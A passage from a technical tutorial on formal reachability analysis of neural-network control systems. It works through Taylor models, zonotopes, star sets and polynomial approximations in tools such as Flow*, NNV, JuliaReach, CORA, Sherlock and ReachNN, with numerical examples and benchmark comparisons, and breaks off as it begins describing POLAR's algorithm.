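The choice of variable can greatly affect the width of the remainder. Chen multiplies −x + x² and 1 + 2x − x², each with a remainder of [−0.1, 0.1], for x in [2, 4]. With order 2, the product's remainder is 413 wide. Writing the same functions in terms of y = x − 3, which ranges over [−1, 1], reduces the width to about 23. Tools therefore shift and rescale their variables before multiplying.

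### Enclosing the solution of a differential equation

The solution of x′ = f(x) from x₀ satisfies

x(t) = x₀ + ∫₀ᵗ f(x(s)) ds.

The right-hand side defines the Picard operator, which maps any candidate function g to x₀ + ∫₀ᵗ f(g(s)) ds. The solution is the function that the operator leaves unchanged. Flow\* uses this operator twice, first to find a polynomial and then to check a remainder.

Suppose the plant is x′ = x² + u and the controller outputs 1 for every state in the current set, [0, 0.5]. The equation is then x′ = 1 + x², which Chen and colleagues also use as their example. We want a flowpipe for the first 0.1 time units.

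To find a polynomial of order 2, start with the constant function x₀. The Picard operator turns it into x₀ + t + x₀²t. The last term has degree 3, counting both variables, so we drop it and keep x₀ + t. Applying the operator again gives

x₀ + t + x₀²t + x₀t² + t³/3.

Dropping the terms above degree 2 leaves x₀ + t as before, so this is our polynomial.

Next we need a remainder. If it is [0, c], the state during the time step lies between 0 and 0.5 + 0.1 + c, so its square is at most (0.6 + c)². The Picard operator adds 1 to this square and integrates over at most 0.1 time units. The result is x₀ + t plus a new remainder of [0, 0.1·(0.6 + c)²]. The check succeeds if the new remainder lies inside the old one. Otherwise, we double c and try again, rounding upper bounds up.

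| Trial remainder | New remainder | Inside the trial remainder? |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.02] | [0, 0.0385] | no |
| [0, 0.04] | [0, 0.0410] | no |
| [0, 0.08] | [0, 0.0463] | yes |

A successful check proves that the solution lies inside the Taylor model. The Picard operator maps the Taylor model into itself, so applying it repeatedly to any continuous function inside the model gives functions that are also inside. For a locally Lipschitz f, these functions converge to the solution, so the solution is inside as well. The check also proves that the solution exists for the whole time step, which is not obvious for equations whose solutions can go to infinity in finite time.

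(Chen instead uses Schauder's fixed-point theorem, and describes the set of continuous functions inside a Taylor model as compact. This is not true in general, since the set contains functions that oscillate arbitrarily fast, but the conclusion holds anyway.)

Applying the operator a few more times shrinks the remainder to [0, 0.0412]. The flowpipe is therefore x₀ + t + [0, 0.0412], for x₀ in [0, 0.5] and t in [0, 0.1]. At the end of the step, its range is [0.1, 0.6412]. The exact solution of the differential equation, tan(t + arctan x₀), has a range of about [0.1003, 0.6320] at that time.

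With order 3, the polynomial includes the terms x₀²t, x₀t² and t³/3, and the same kind of check gives a remainder of [0, 0.0043], about a tenth as wide. The upper bound at t = 0.1 falls from 0.6412 to 0.6347.

For the next time step, the tool uses the Taylor model at t = 0.1 as the new initial set. With order 2 this is x₀ + 0.1 + [0, 0.0412], which still links each state to the x₀ it came from. If f contains a function such as a sine, the tool first replaces it with a Taylor model.

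### The wrapping effect

The remainder of a Taylor model with several variables is a box, with one interval for each variable. Boxes are easy to compute with, but they fit badly around rotated sets.

The plant x₁′ = −x₂, x₂′ = x₁ rotates every state around the origin at a constant speed. If the initial set is the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] and each time step rotates it by 45 degrees, then after one step its corners lie on the axes, √2 ≈ 1.41 from the origin. The smallest upright box around it is therefore √2 times as wide as the original square. If the tool keeps only this box, the next step rotates the box and enlarges it by √2 again. After eight steps the exact set is back where it started, but the computed box is (√2)⁸ = 16 times as wide and has 256 times the area.

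Smaller time steps make this worse. Each rotation by 22.5 degrees widens the box by a factor of only about 1.31, but a full turn takes sixteen of them, so the final box is about 72 times as wide as the original. As the steps shrink further, the factor for a full turn approaches e^(2π), or about 535.

To avoid this, the tool can store the rotation as a matrix R and represent the set as R applied to the square. After eight steps, the set is R⁸ applied to the square. The tool multiplies the matrices before computing a box, and because R⁸ is the identity matrix, the box is the original square. The polynomial part of a Taylor model combines the rotations in this way automatically. It is ((x₁ − x₂)/√2, (x₁ + x₂)/√2) after one step and (x₁, x₂) after eight, where x₁ and x₂ now stand for the initial values.

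The remainders need separate treatment, because each step adds a new one. If J₁, J₂ and so on are the error boxes from the individual steps, the total error after k steps lies in

Rᵏ⁻¹J₁ + Rᵏ⁻²J₂ + … + Jₖ.

A tool with symbolic remainders stores the matrices and the boxes separately and evaluates this sum only when it needs an interval. If every step adds an error of up to ε in each variable, the sum gives a total error of about 9.7ε in each variable after eight steps of 45 degrees. Boxing the error after every step gives 36.2ε. However, the list of boxes grows with every step. The tool can merge old entries into one box, but this adds some wrapping.

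A nonlinear plant has no fixed matrix R, but a tool can treat the linear part of each step in this way and add a bound on the rest to the new error box. POLAR also applies the idea to the network, where each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights. Another remedy is preconditioning, which chooses a new coordinate system at each step so that the box lines up better with the set.

For linear plants, tools can use a family of sets that is closed under linear maps, such as zonotopes. A rotated zonotope is another zonotope, so tools don't have to enclose it in a box. This is one reason linear systems are so much easier to analyse. Chen and Sankaranarayanan's 2022 survey reports that such methods could analyse linear systems with more than a billion state variables, but nonlinear ones with only tens.

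### Step size, order and splitting

Shorter time steps, a higher order or smaller initial sets usually make a flowpipe tighter, but all three take more computing time.

In the order-3 example above, halving the time step to 0.05 reduces the remainder for one step from 0.0043 to about 0.0008, but the tool then needs twice as many steps, and the error from each step carries over to the next. If a step is too long, no remainder passes the check. With the polynomial x₀ + t and the same way of bounding the square, this happens for steps longer than about 0.31, although every solution from [0, 0.5] exists until about time 1.1.

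Some systems need extremely short steps. For one of Chen and colleagues' test systems, a model of blood-vessel growth with 12 state variables, the flowpipe computation works with a step of 10⁻⁸ but fails with a larger one. They computed 200 steps in 34 seconds, covering only two millionths of a time unit.

Raising the order lengthens the polynomials. A polynomial of degree k in n variables can have C(n + k, k) terms, which for six variables is 210 terms at degree 4 and 3,003 at degree 8. On a jet-engine model with two state variables, Chen computed 100 flowpipes in 2.3 seconds with order 5, 19.4 seconds with order 8 and 47.3 seconds with order 11. In these runs, Flow\* reused earlier results when refining a remainder, because the polynomial does not change and only the intervals need to be recomputed. Without this reuse, order 11 took 312.6 seconds.

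Flow\* can also adjust the step size or the order during the computation, as long as the remainder of each step stays below a chosen limit. For the Brusselator, a model of a chemical reaction with two state variables, varying the step size reduced the computation time from 15.9 to 4.7 seconds but made the final enclosure about 18% wider in both variables.

When the initial set is too large, the usual remedy is to split it, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Chen compared Flow\* with VNODE-LP, an interval-based tool, on a pendulum hanging from a spring, which has four state variables. From a large initial set, VNODE-LP failed even at its maximum order. With the set split into 10 parts along each axis, or 10,000 boxes, it finished in 1,218 seconds. Flow\* produced a comparable enclosure in 532 seconds without splitting.

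Taylor models are not always better. On a predator–prey model with a single initial state x₀, VNODE-LP was faster and more accurate. The polynomial in a Taylor model tracks how the result depends on x₀, which doesn't help when x₀ has only one value.

Chen and Sankaranarayanan write that Flow\*'s running time and error vary vastly with its settings, and that choosing good settings requires a better understanding of how the settings interact. An engineer may therefore need to try several combinations before a proof succeeds.

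### What the result proves

The flowpipes contain every state reachable up to the horizon, so the system is safe up to the horizon if none of them intersects the unsafe set. If one does, the result is inconclusive. A failed remainder check is also inconclusive, because it means that the tool could not enclose the motion with its current settings.

In the example x′ = 1 + x², suppose the states with x ≥ 0.635 are unsafe. At t = 0.1 the order-2 flowpipe reaches up to 0.6412, so it cannot prove safety, but the order-3 flowpipe reaches only 0.6347 and can. If the limit is 0.633 instead, both flowpipes cross it, although the highest state the system actually reaches is about 0.6320, so a tool needs a finer enclosure to prove safety. If the limit is 0.63, no enclosure can prove safety because the system is unsafe, which a simulation from x₀ = 0.5 is enough to show.

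Chen and Sankaranarayanan give an example with two versions of an algorithm that controls an insulin pump. For one version, Flow\* proved that the patient's blood glucose stays below 260 mg/dl for 24 hours. For the other, it could not prove this. The failure could be due to either the pump or the enclosure, so it does not show that the second version is dangerous.

In practice, engineers simulate the system to look for a violation and refine the enclosure if they find none. Neither step is guaranteed to succeed in the available time, especially if the system is barely safe or very few initial states lead to a violation.

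A third option is to compute a set that contains only reachable states. *Under-approximate Flowpipes for Non-linear Continuous Systems* (Chen, Sankaranarayanan and Ábrahám, 2014) does this by enclosing the motion backwards in time. If the backward enclosure of a state y lies entirely inside the initial set, the system must have started there, so y is reachable. If y is also unsafe, this proves a safety violation. The method is for differential equations without a neural network in the loop.

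## Enclosing only the controller's output range: NNV, JuliaReach and CORA

The simplest way to include the controller in this loop is to compute the range of its outputs and pass it to the plant solver. This gives poor bounds even in the one-dimensional example. The initial set is [−1, 1] and the controller computes −x, so its outputs also fill [−1, 1]. The plant solver receives separate intervals for the state and the input, so it has to allow every combination of the two, including x = 1 with u = 1, which takes the state to 1.5 after half a time unit. The next two enclosures are therefore [−1.5, 1.5] and [−2.25, 2.25], while the exact sets are [−0.5, 0.5] and [−0.25, 0.25]. After ten steps, the computed bound is almost 58 and the exact one is about 0.001.

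Both intervals at the first step are exact, so a better range computation would not help. The error comes from ignoring how the control depends on the state. At x = 1 the controller outputs −1, but the intervals also allow an output of 1. An enclosure that omits this dependence is a range enclosure.

More frequent control does not help either. Each control step of length δ multiplies the bound by 1 + δ. Over one time unit, the bound grows by a factor of 2.25 for δ = 0.5 and about 2.59 for δ = 0.1, approaching e ≈ 2.72 as δ shrinks.

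### Splitting the initial set

Smaller initial sets restore part of the link between state and input. Suppose a tool cuts [−1, 1] into 20 equal pieces and analyses each one separately. On the piece [0.9, 1], the inputs fill [−1, −0.9], so the next states lie in [0.4, 0.55]. The 20 results cover [−0.55, 0.55], which is close to the exact set.

The improvement is temporary because each piece's width grows by a factor of 1.5 at every step, even though its centre moves halfway to 0. The overall bound falls to about 0.29 after three steps, then rises again and exceeds 1 after eight. If the tool splits again at every step into pieces no wider than 0.1, the bound levels off a little below 0.1.

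With n state variables, the same resolution needs 20ⁿ pieces, or 64 million for n = 6. Tools therefore use richer sets than boxes to retain more of the link between the plant's state and the controller's output.

### Zonotopes

As before, a zonotope has a centre c and generators gᵢ, each multiplied by a factor αᵢ between −1 and 1. A linear layer with weight matrix W and bias b maps this set exactly to the zonotope with centre Wc + b and generators Wgᵢ. The factors αᵢ stay the same, so they still link each output point to the input it came from. Bounds on any coordinate are quick to compute as the centre's entry plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of the generators' entries.

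Only the activation functions cause errors. If a ReLU's input y cannot be negative, the ReLU leaves it unchanged, and if y cannot be positive, the output is 0. Otherwise y lies between some l < 0 and u > 0, and the tool encloses the graph of the ReLU in a parallelogram:

ReLU(y) lies in λy + μ + μβ, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

Here β is a new factor between −1 and 1, which adds one generator per unstable neuron.

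In the one-dimensional example, x = α and both neurons have inputs in [−1, 1]. So λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25, and the enclosures are

- ReLU(x): 0.5α + 0.25 + 0.25β₁
- ReLU(−x): −0.5α + 0.25 + 0.25β₂

Subtracting the first from the second gives −α + 0.25β₂ − 0.25β₁, whose range of [−1.5, 1.5] is wider than the true range of [−1, 1]. But if the plant solver keeps the factor α, the next state is x + 0.5u = 0.5α + 0.125β₂ − 0.125β₁, which lies in [−0.75, 0.75]. This interval is half as wide as the [−1.5, 1.5] the solver would get from the exact range of u without its link to x.

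### Star sets and NNV

A star set generalises a zonotope. It also has a centre and vectors, called basis vectors, but its factors αᵢ must satisfy a condition called the predicate instead of the limits −1 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1. In NNV, a Matlab tool for neural networks and closed loops, the predicate is a list of linear inequalities. Such a star can represent any bounded polyhedron, including asymmetric ones such as a triangle, whereas every zonotope is symmetric about its centre.

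*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a 2019 survey with code, gives two rules for passing a star through a network. A linear layer changes the vectors and leaves the predicate unchanged. Fixing whether a ReLU is active adds an inequality to the predicate. For an exact result, the tool splits the star at every unstable ReLU into two copies, one where the ReLU's input y satisfies y ≥ 0 and one where y ≤ 0. In the second copy, it sets the ReLU's output to 0.

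To avoid splitting, the tool can introduce a new variable β for the neuron's output, as *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) describes for image networks. Three inequalities confine β to the triangle around the ReLU's graph:

β ≥ 0, β ≥ y, and β ≤ λ(y − l).

The triangle has half the area of the parallelogram. If the state and the input share their factors, it gives an exact next enclosure of [−0.5, 0.5] in the one-dimensional example. However, finding l and u for a neuron now requires solving linear programs. NNV solves fewer of these by first making a quick estimate of l and u from the ranges of the factors.

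In *NNV*, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) measured this trade-off on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 ReLU networks for aircraft collision avoidance. They tested two safety properties of the networks without a plant. Each property holds for 42 of the 45.

| Method in NNV | Property 3: proofs | Property 3: time | Property 4: proofs | Property 4: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact stars | 42 | 1,371 s | 42 | 470 s |
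| Stars with triangles | 29 | 52 s | 32 | 19 s |
| Zonotopes | 2 | 3 s | 1 | 5 s |

Zonotopes were fast but proved almost nothing. An older NNV method, which stores polyhedra directly, timed out on most of the networks because linear maps of polyhedra are slow to compute.

In a closed loop, NNV preserves the link between the state and the control input if the plant is linear and in discrete time. Both are linear functions of the same factors, so the next state is too. For nonlinear plants, NNV relies on CORA's zonotope methods. A zonotope has no predicate, so the conversion loses the inequalities that related the variables.

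Tran and colleagues analysed an adaptive cruise control with both kinds of plant. The controller has five layers of 20 ReLU neurons and acts every 0.1 seconds. The car in front brakes suddenly, and for the next five seconds the car behind must keep a distance of at least 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds times its own speed. With the linear plant, NNV proved safety in 9.6 seconds for the front car's initial speeds between 29 and 30 metres per second, while the system was unsafe for initial speeds below 27.

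They then added a small friction term to the plant, and NNV found the system unsafe in every case tested. Loose enclosures don't explain this result, because when an overapproximation intersects the unsafe set, NNV runs 1,000 random simulations and reports "unsafe" only if one of them violates the requirement. Tran and colleagues call the result surprising and suggest that the controller does worse with friction because it was trained on the linear model.

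NNV still uses star sets, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). For larger networks and input sets, it now also offers a method based on conformal prediction. That method gives only probabilistic guarantees, so it is not sound in the sense used here.

### Taylor models for the plant, zonotopes for the network: JuliaReach

Taylor models work well for nonlinear plants and zonotopes for networks, but neither converts exactly into the other. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* (Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe, 2021) describes how JuliaReach, a reachability toolbox, limits the precision lost in converting between them.

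To turn a Taylor model into a zonotope, the tool keeps the linear terms as generators and encloses everything else in a box. Their example has two components, with x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1] and no remainder:

- p₁ = 1.7 − 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.6x₁²
- p₂ = 1.2 + 0.3x₁ + 0.8x₂ + 0.6x₂²

Each quadratic term lies in [0, 0.6], or 0.3 ± 0.3. The zonotope therefore has centre (2, 1.5), generators (−0.5, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.8) for the linear terms, and generators (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3) for the box. Schilling and colleagues call this a structured zonotope, meaning that it has one generator per dimension for the linear part and one per dimension for the box. It converts exactly to a Taylor model, in which p₁ becomes 2 − 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ + [−0.3, 0.3]. Converting back does not enlarge the set, but it cannot recover the quadratic term's dependence on x₁.

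At each control step, JuliaReach makes a zonotope from the state's Taylor model and passes it through the network. It reduces the output to a structured zonotope and converts that to a Taylor model for the inputs. It then adds these inputs to the state's original Taylor model and runs the plant solver. Converting the state to a zonotope therefore never degrades its Taylor model, which preserves the dependencies among the state variables from one control step to the next.

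The algorithm loses the link between state and input because it gives the inputs their own variables. In the one-dimensional example, the network's zonotope has the range [−1.5, 1.5], so the next enclosure is [−1.75, 1.75], which is wider than the enclosure from exact ranges.

The method does much better on realistic problems with small initial sets than on this example. Schilling and colleagues report that JuliaReach was the first tool to analyse every problem in the 2021 ARCH-COMP category for neural-network controllers. One was the unicycle, which has four state variables, a controller with 500 hidden neurons, and 50 control steps to reach a small target. The trajectories enter the target only at the last moment, so the proof needs tight enclosures.

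Without splitting the initial set, JuliaReach proved that three of the four variables end inside the target, but its enclosure of the vertical position was slightly too wide. Schilling and colleagues then split the set into three parts along one axis and eight along another, and all 24 proofs succeeded in a total of 93 seconds. Splitting only the two variables that mattered took less computation than a full grid would have, but the user has to find out which variables to split.

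### Polynomial zonotopes and CORA

CORA avoids the conversion by using one representation for both the network and the plant. A polynomial zonotope allows products and powers of its factors, so it consists of all points

c + Σᵢ (α₁^E₁ᵢ · … · αₚ^Eₚᵢ) Gᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼHⱼ,

where the exponents E are whole numbers and all factors lie between −1 and 1. The factors αₖ can appear in several terms and so carry dependence. Each βⱼ appears only once and usually represents an error. For example, (α, α²) describes a piece of a parabola, while any ordinary zonotope that contains it must also contain the area between the curve's endpoints.

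Applying a polynomial map to a polynomial zonotope gives another polynomial zonotope, with no error. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) uses this property to pass sets through a network layer by layer. The method computes linear layers exactly. For each neuron, it bounds the input, replaces the activation function with a quadratic polynomial on that interval, and adds an interval that bounds the approximation error.

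For an unstable ReLU, one choice is the parabola that touches 0 at l and reaches u at u:

g(y) = u(y − l)²/(u − l)².

On [−1, 1] this is 0.25(y + 1)², and the error lies in [−0.25, 0], a band half as high as the parallelogram. In the one-dimensional example, the quadratic terms of the two neurons cancel and the controller's output becomes −α + [−0.25, 0.25]. If the state keeps the same α, the next enclosure is [−0.625, 0.625].

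The parabola fits poorly if one bound is much farther from zero than the other. For l = −1 and u = 9, the error ranges from −0.09 to about 1.78, so the band is about twice as high as the parallelogram, whose height is 0.9. Kochdumper and colleagues therefore suggest computing several approximations and keeping the one with the smallest error. (Their formula for the parallelogram swaps the lower and upper error bounds, which would make the interval empty.) For sigmoid and tanh neurons, they usually got better results by fitting a polynomial to ten sample points than by using a Taylor expansion.

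The polynomial gets longer with each layer, so the tool has to simplify the set regularly by replacing small terms with independent ones, which loses part of the dependence. Wang and colleagues also point out that the factors of a polynomial zonotope are not the initial state variables, so even a set with the right shape does not show which initial state leads to which point. They therefore class CORA with the tools that enclose only ranges, although its sets can record much more than an interval does.

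### Replacing Taylor polynomials with Chebyshev polynomials

A Taylor polynomial is most accurate near its expansion point, but a reachability tool needs accuracy across the whole set. For example, the Taylor series of the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ) around 0 converges only for |y| < π, because the denominator is 0 at the complex numbers πi and −πi. On a wider interval, adding terms makes the approximation worse.

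*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) instead uses a polynomial that matches the function at points spread over the whole interval, more densely near the ends. The table shows the largest error for the sigmoid on [−4, 4].

| Degree | Taylor | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |

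The rest of the method does not change, so the set is still a polynomial zonotope and the result is sound as long as the error interval is correct. Xie and Alanwar prove that for functions like the sigmoid, no Taylor degree gives accurate enclosures on intervals that extend further from the centre than the function's nearest complex singularity. For tanh, this limit around 0 is π/2, and for a sigmoid it is inversely proportional to the steepness.

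The effect is smaller in closed loops. In one test, on a four-variable oscillator called TORA, the Taylor and Chebyshev versions agree to eight significant digits with the standard initial set. They differ only when the initial set is much larger. With a sigmoid controller, the degree-4 Taylor version can complete all ten control steps from a set up to about 76 times as wide as the standard one, and the Chebyshev version up to 102 times. With a tanh controller, the factors are 108 and 181.

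For polynomial plants without such activation functions, the two versions give identical results. Chebyshev polynomials gave no improvement on a ReLU controller and did slightly worse on separate ReLU layers. Splitting the set can also make up for part of the difference. On an oscillator without a neural network, the Taylor version had to split a set in two that the Chebyshev version handled whole.

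Xie and Alanwar compare the two kinds of polynomial within their own program, so the results do not show how much CORA would gain. Kochdumper and colleagues already fit sigmoid neurons over the whole interval, so the gain for those neurons could be smaller. The proofs apply to a discrete-time approximation of the plant, so to cover the real motion, a tool would have to add a bound on the discretisation error and enclose the states between steps.

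### Linear bound propagation: alpha-beta-CROWN

The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN works backwards through the network instead of passing a set forward. It starts from an output and finds two linear functions of the input, one that is never above the output and one that is never below it.

The procedure starts with the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons. To get a lower bound, it replaces each neuron with a positive weight by a linear lower bound, and each neuron with a negative weight by a linear upper bound. It then substitutes the previous layer's formula and repeats this until only the network's inputs remain. For a stable ReLU, both bounds are exact. For an unstable one, they are

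αy ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ λ(y − l),

where λ = u/(u − l) as before and α can be any slope from 0 to 1.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial for control engineers, apply this to the whole loop instead of the network alone. The user writes the plant's discrete-time update and the controller as one function, and the tool bounds its outputs. In the one-dimensional example, this function is

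x + 0.5·ReLU(−x) − 0.5·ReLU(x).

Replacing ReLU(−x) with −αx and ReLU(x) with 0.5x + 0.5 gives the lower bound (0.75 − 0.5α)x − 0.25. Its minimum on [−1, 1] is −1 + 0.5α. The best choice, α = 1, gives −0.5, which is exact. The upper bound is 0.5 by symmetry.

Setting α = 0 gives the tightest bound on the controller's output, the exact range [−1, 1], whereas α = 1 gives [−2, 2]. But with α = 0, the bound on the next state is no better than [−1, 1], so the best approximation of the controller's output alone can be a poor one for the closed loop.

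If the bounds are too loose, the tool splits the input box and tries again. Li and colleagues describe one rule, which is to split the variable with the largest product of interval width and coefficient size in the linear bound. This favours variables that affect the output. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once, which makes splitting much faster.

To cover several steps, Li and colleagues bound the state after each step by a box and start the next step from that box. This keeps the link between state and control within each step but discards the links among state variables between steps, so the wrapping effect returns. Their approach also assumes a discrete-time plant. For differential equations, Wang and colleagues combined alpha-beta-CROWN with Flow\*, but passed Flow\* only an interval for the control input. This loses the link between state and control, which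 the same verifier can keep if it is connected to the plant differently.

### When a range is good enough

The table compares the approximations above by the largest possible |x| after one step of the one-dimensional example, first when the plant solver receives only the controller's output range, and then when it also receives the input's dependence on the state.

| Treatment of each ReLU | Controller's range | Next bound, range only | Next bound, with the link |
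|---|---|---|---|
| Exact split | [−1, 1] | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Triangle | [−1, 1] | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Parabola with error band | [−1.25, 1.25] | 1.625 | 0.625 |
| Parallelogram | [−1.5, 1.5] | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Keeping the link lowers the bound by 1 in every row, while the choice of approximation changes it by at most 0.25.

Passing only ranges still has practical advantages. Developers can connect an existing network verifier to an existing plant solver, and later replace either one with a better version. The soundness proof from the previous section applies as long as both tools are sound. Wang and colleagues add that such combinations often perform well on simple problems because both tools are mature.

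Whether the lost link matters depends largely on whether the controller or the plant itself keeps the system stable. Without its controller, the plant x′ = u stays where it is, so an analysis that ignores how the controller responds to the state cannot show that the state shrinks. The plant x′ = −3x + u moves towards 0 by itself. With the same controller and control step, the range-only calculation multiplies the bound by about 0.48 at each step, so the enclosure shrinks even without the link.

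A short horizon or a small initial set can also keep the error tolerable. If the one-dimensional example starts within 0.001 of 0, the range-only bound after ten steps is still below 0.06. With larger sets and nonlinear plants, the errors build up, and splitting becomes the main remedy. On the TORA problem with a ReLU controller, JuliaReach had to split so heavily that the analysis took 2,040 seconds. Sherlock, a tool that approximates the controller by a polynomial in the state, took 30 seconds.

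## Enclosing the controller as a function: Sherlock, ReachNN and POLAR

Sherlock, ReachNN and POLAR give the plant solver a formula for the control input instead of a range. The formula is a polynomial in the state plus an error interval. In the one-dimensional example, suppose a tool has proved that the controller's output lies in −x + [−ε, ε] for every x in [−1, 1]. After one control step, the state then lies in

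x₀ + 0.5·(−x₀ + [−ε, ε]) = 0.5x₀ + [−0.5ε, 0.5ε].

Both terms in x₀ refer to the same initial state, so they partly cancel. The resulting bound on |x| is 0.5 + 0.5ε, which is close to the exact value of 0.5 if ε is small. Using only the controller's exact range gave a looser bound of 1.5.

At later control steps, the state is a Taylor model in x₀. Substituting it into the controller's polynomial gives the control input as another Taylor model in x₀, so the plant solver can still combine the input with the state. Wang and colleagues point out, however, that polynomials in many variables take a lot of computation.

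Sherlock and ReachNN fit one polynomial to the whole network. Verisig 2.0 and POLAR approximate each activation function separately and combine the results layer by layer.

### Sherlock: regression with a bounded error

An earlier version of Sherlock computed only the output ranges of ReLU networks. Dutta and colleagues extended it to fit polynomials. At each control step, the tool does the following:

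1. It evaluates the network at sample states from the current set and fits a polynomial to the results by regression.
2. It divides the set into pieces and approximates the polynomial by a linear function on each piece, until the error is below a chosen tolerance.
3. It bounds the difference between the network and this piecewise linear function from above and below.
4. It widens these bounds by the error from step 2 to get the error interval.

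Step 2 avoids comparing the network with the polynomial directly, which is a mixed-integer nonlinear problem. Dutta and colleagues say that such problems are too large for current solvers even when the network is tiny. Once both functions are piecewise linear, a mixed-integer linear program can compare them. Sherlock also uses the network's gradient to find good candidates quickly, and uses the solver only to check whether a slightly better one exists.

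The choice of samples affects how well the polynomial fits, but the error interval is valid for any choice. In the one-dimensional example, 2,001 simulations missed the altered controller's narrow spike, and regression on the same 2,001 points returns exactly −x. Step 3 then detects the spike, and the error interval becomes [0, 4]. This enclosure is loose but sound, and the engineer can see from its width that there is a problem. For the original controller, the polynomial is also −x, but the error is zero.

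Dutta and colleagues show the benefit on TORA, the four-variable oscillator, with a controller of 300 ReLU neurons and an initial set 0.01 wide in each variable. When they passed only the controller's output range to Flow\*, the error grew too large to continue after two control steps. With the polynomial and its error interval, the computation continued past 20 steps.

### ReachNN: Bernstein polynomials and a Lipschitz bound

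Sherlock relies on the network being piecewise linear, although Dutta and colleagues say that a piecewise linear approximation would extend it to other activation functions. ReachNN needs only a Lipschitz constant L for the network, which bounds how fast the output can change with the input, so it also handles networks that mix ReLU, sigmoid and tanh neurons.

ReachNN approximates the network by a Bernstein polynomial. For a function f of one variable on [a, b], the Bernstein polynomial of order k is

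p(x) = Σᵢ f(a + i(b − a)/k) · C(k, i) · tⁱ(1 − t)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, with t = (x − a)/(b − a),

where i runs from 0 to k. The formula is a weighted average of f at k + 1 evenly spaced points. The weights are the probabilities of getting i heads in k tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability t, so points near x count most. At order 1, p is the straight line between the endpoints of the graph. The definition requires no derivative, so kinks are not a problem. For several variables, the points form a grid and the weights are products of the one-variable weights.

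To find L, ReachNN multiplies bounds for the individual layers. A ReLU or tanh layer with weight matrix W contributes at most the norm of W, and a sigmoid layer a quarter of that, because the sigmoid's slope never exceeds ¼. In the one-dimensional example, each of the two weight matrices has norm √2, which gives L = 2, although the controller's true slope is never steeper than 1. (ReachNN can lower these bounds when it knows the range of each neuron's input.)

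In the ReachNN paper, Huang and colleagues give two error bounds. The first follows from the theory of Bernstein polynomials. For one input, it is half of L times the interval's width, divided by the square root of the order. In the example, this bound is 2 at order 1, which is too large to be useful, and reducing it to 0.01 would require order 40,000.

The second bound divides the set into small boxes and compares the polynomial with the network at the centre of each. Between the centre and any point of the box, neither function can change by more than L times half the box's diagonal, so the error anywhere is at most the largest error at a centre plus L times the full diagonal. In the example, the order-1 polynomial is −x and the error at every centre is zero. With 400 boxes, L times the diagonal is 2·2/400 = 0.01, so the controller's output lies in −x + [−0.01, 0.01] and the next state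 in [−0.505, 0.505].

In ReachNN's tests, this second term sometimes accounted for most of the error. For a ReLU controller on a system with two state variables, Huang and colleagues limited the term to 0.001, and the total error bound was 0.0009995. The polynomial must have matched the network almost perfectly at the centres. For a sigmoid controller on the same system, with the same limit, the total was 0.0077, so most of the error came from the polynomial.

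A third controller for this system mixes ReLU and tanh. Enclosing its output in intervals made the flowpipes blow up after 25 control steps, while ReachNN proved that the system reaches its target after 35 steps.

### Why fits to the whole network get expensive

The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The table shows how many boxes ReachNN's rule requires at one control step if L = 2, the current set is 0.1 wide in each variable, and the second term must not exceed 0.01.

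| State variables | Boxes per axis | Boxes in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29 | 841 |
| 4 | 40 | 2.56 million |
| 6 | 49 | about 14 billion |
| 12 | 70 | about 1.4 × 10²² |

ReachNN\*, a later version of ReachNN, computes in parallel on a graphics processor, which helps, but only to a limited extent. In Huang and colleagues' tests for the POLAR paper, it ran out of memory on TORA, which has only four state variables. When they repeated the test on a machine with 128 gigabytes of memory, one of the four controllers took 13,350 seconds.

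Wang and colleagues write that such whole-network methods cannot handle systems with "more than a few dimensions", because they must sample the input space. This seems right for ReachNN but too strong for Sherlock, which Dutta and colleagues tested on systems with up to 17 state variables. A quadratic polynomial in 17 variables has only 171 coefficients, so a few hundred samples can be enough to fit it.

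Sherlock's difficulty with high dimensions more likely comes from step 2. A straight line can replace x² on an interval of length 0.2 with an error of at most 0.01, so [0, 1] needs five pieces. Dividing six axes this way gives 15,625 boxes, and the mixed-integer program has to cover them all. Sherlock splits only where the polynomial curves too much, so the actual number of boxes depends on the controller. A polynomial of degree 1 needs no splitting.

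### Layer by layer: Verisig 2.0

An activation function has one input no matter how many state variables the system has, so a tool that approximates neurons one at a time never needs a grid over the state space. For a controller with three layers of 64 neurons, it solves 192 one-variable problems per control step.

Verisig 2.0 replaces each sigmoid or tanh with its Taylor polynomial around the centre of the neuron's input range, and bounds the error using the next derivative. It then substitutes the Taylor model of the neuron's input into this polynomial. The method does not work for ReLU because ReLU is not differentiable at zero.

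Remainders can also grow quickly from layer to layer. Suppose a layer receives 64 inputs with remainders of equal width, and every weight is 0.5 or −0.5. Each weighted sum then has a remainder 32 times as wide. A sigmoid's slope is at most ¼, which reduces the factor to at most 8, but two such layers can still multiply the width by 64. Verisig 2.0 counters this growth with preconditioning and with shrink wrapping, which absorbs a remainder into the polynomial by slightly enlarging its coefficients. Even so, Huang and colleagues reported that on a quadrotor model with 12 state variables, the remainders of Verisig 2.0's control inputs had reached 10¹⁵ by the fourth control step.

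### POLAR's algorithm

POLAR also passes Taylor models through the network, but adds Bernstein polynomials and symbolic remainders. It starts from a Taylor model of the current state in the variables x₀. For each layer, it does the following:

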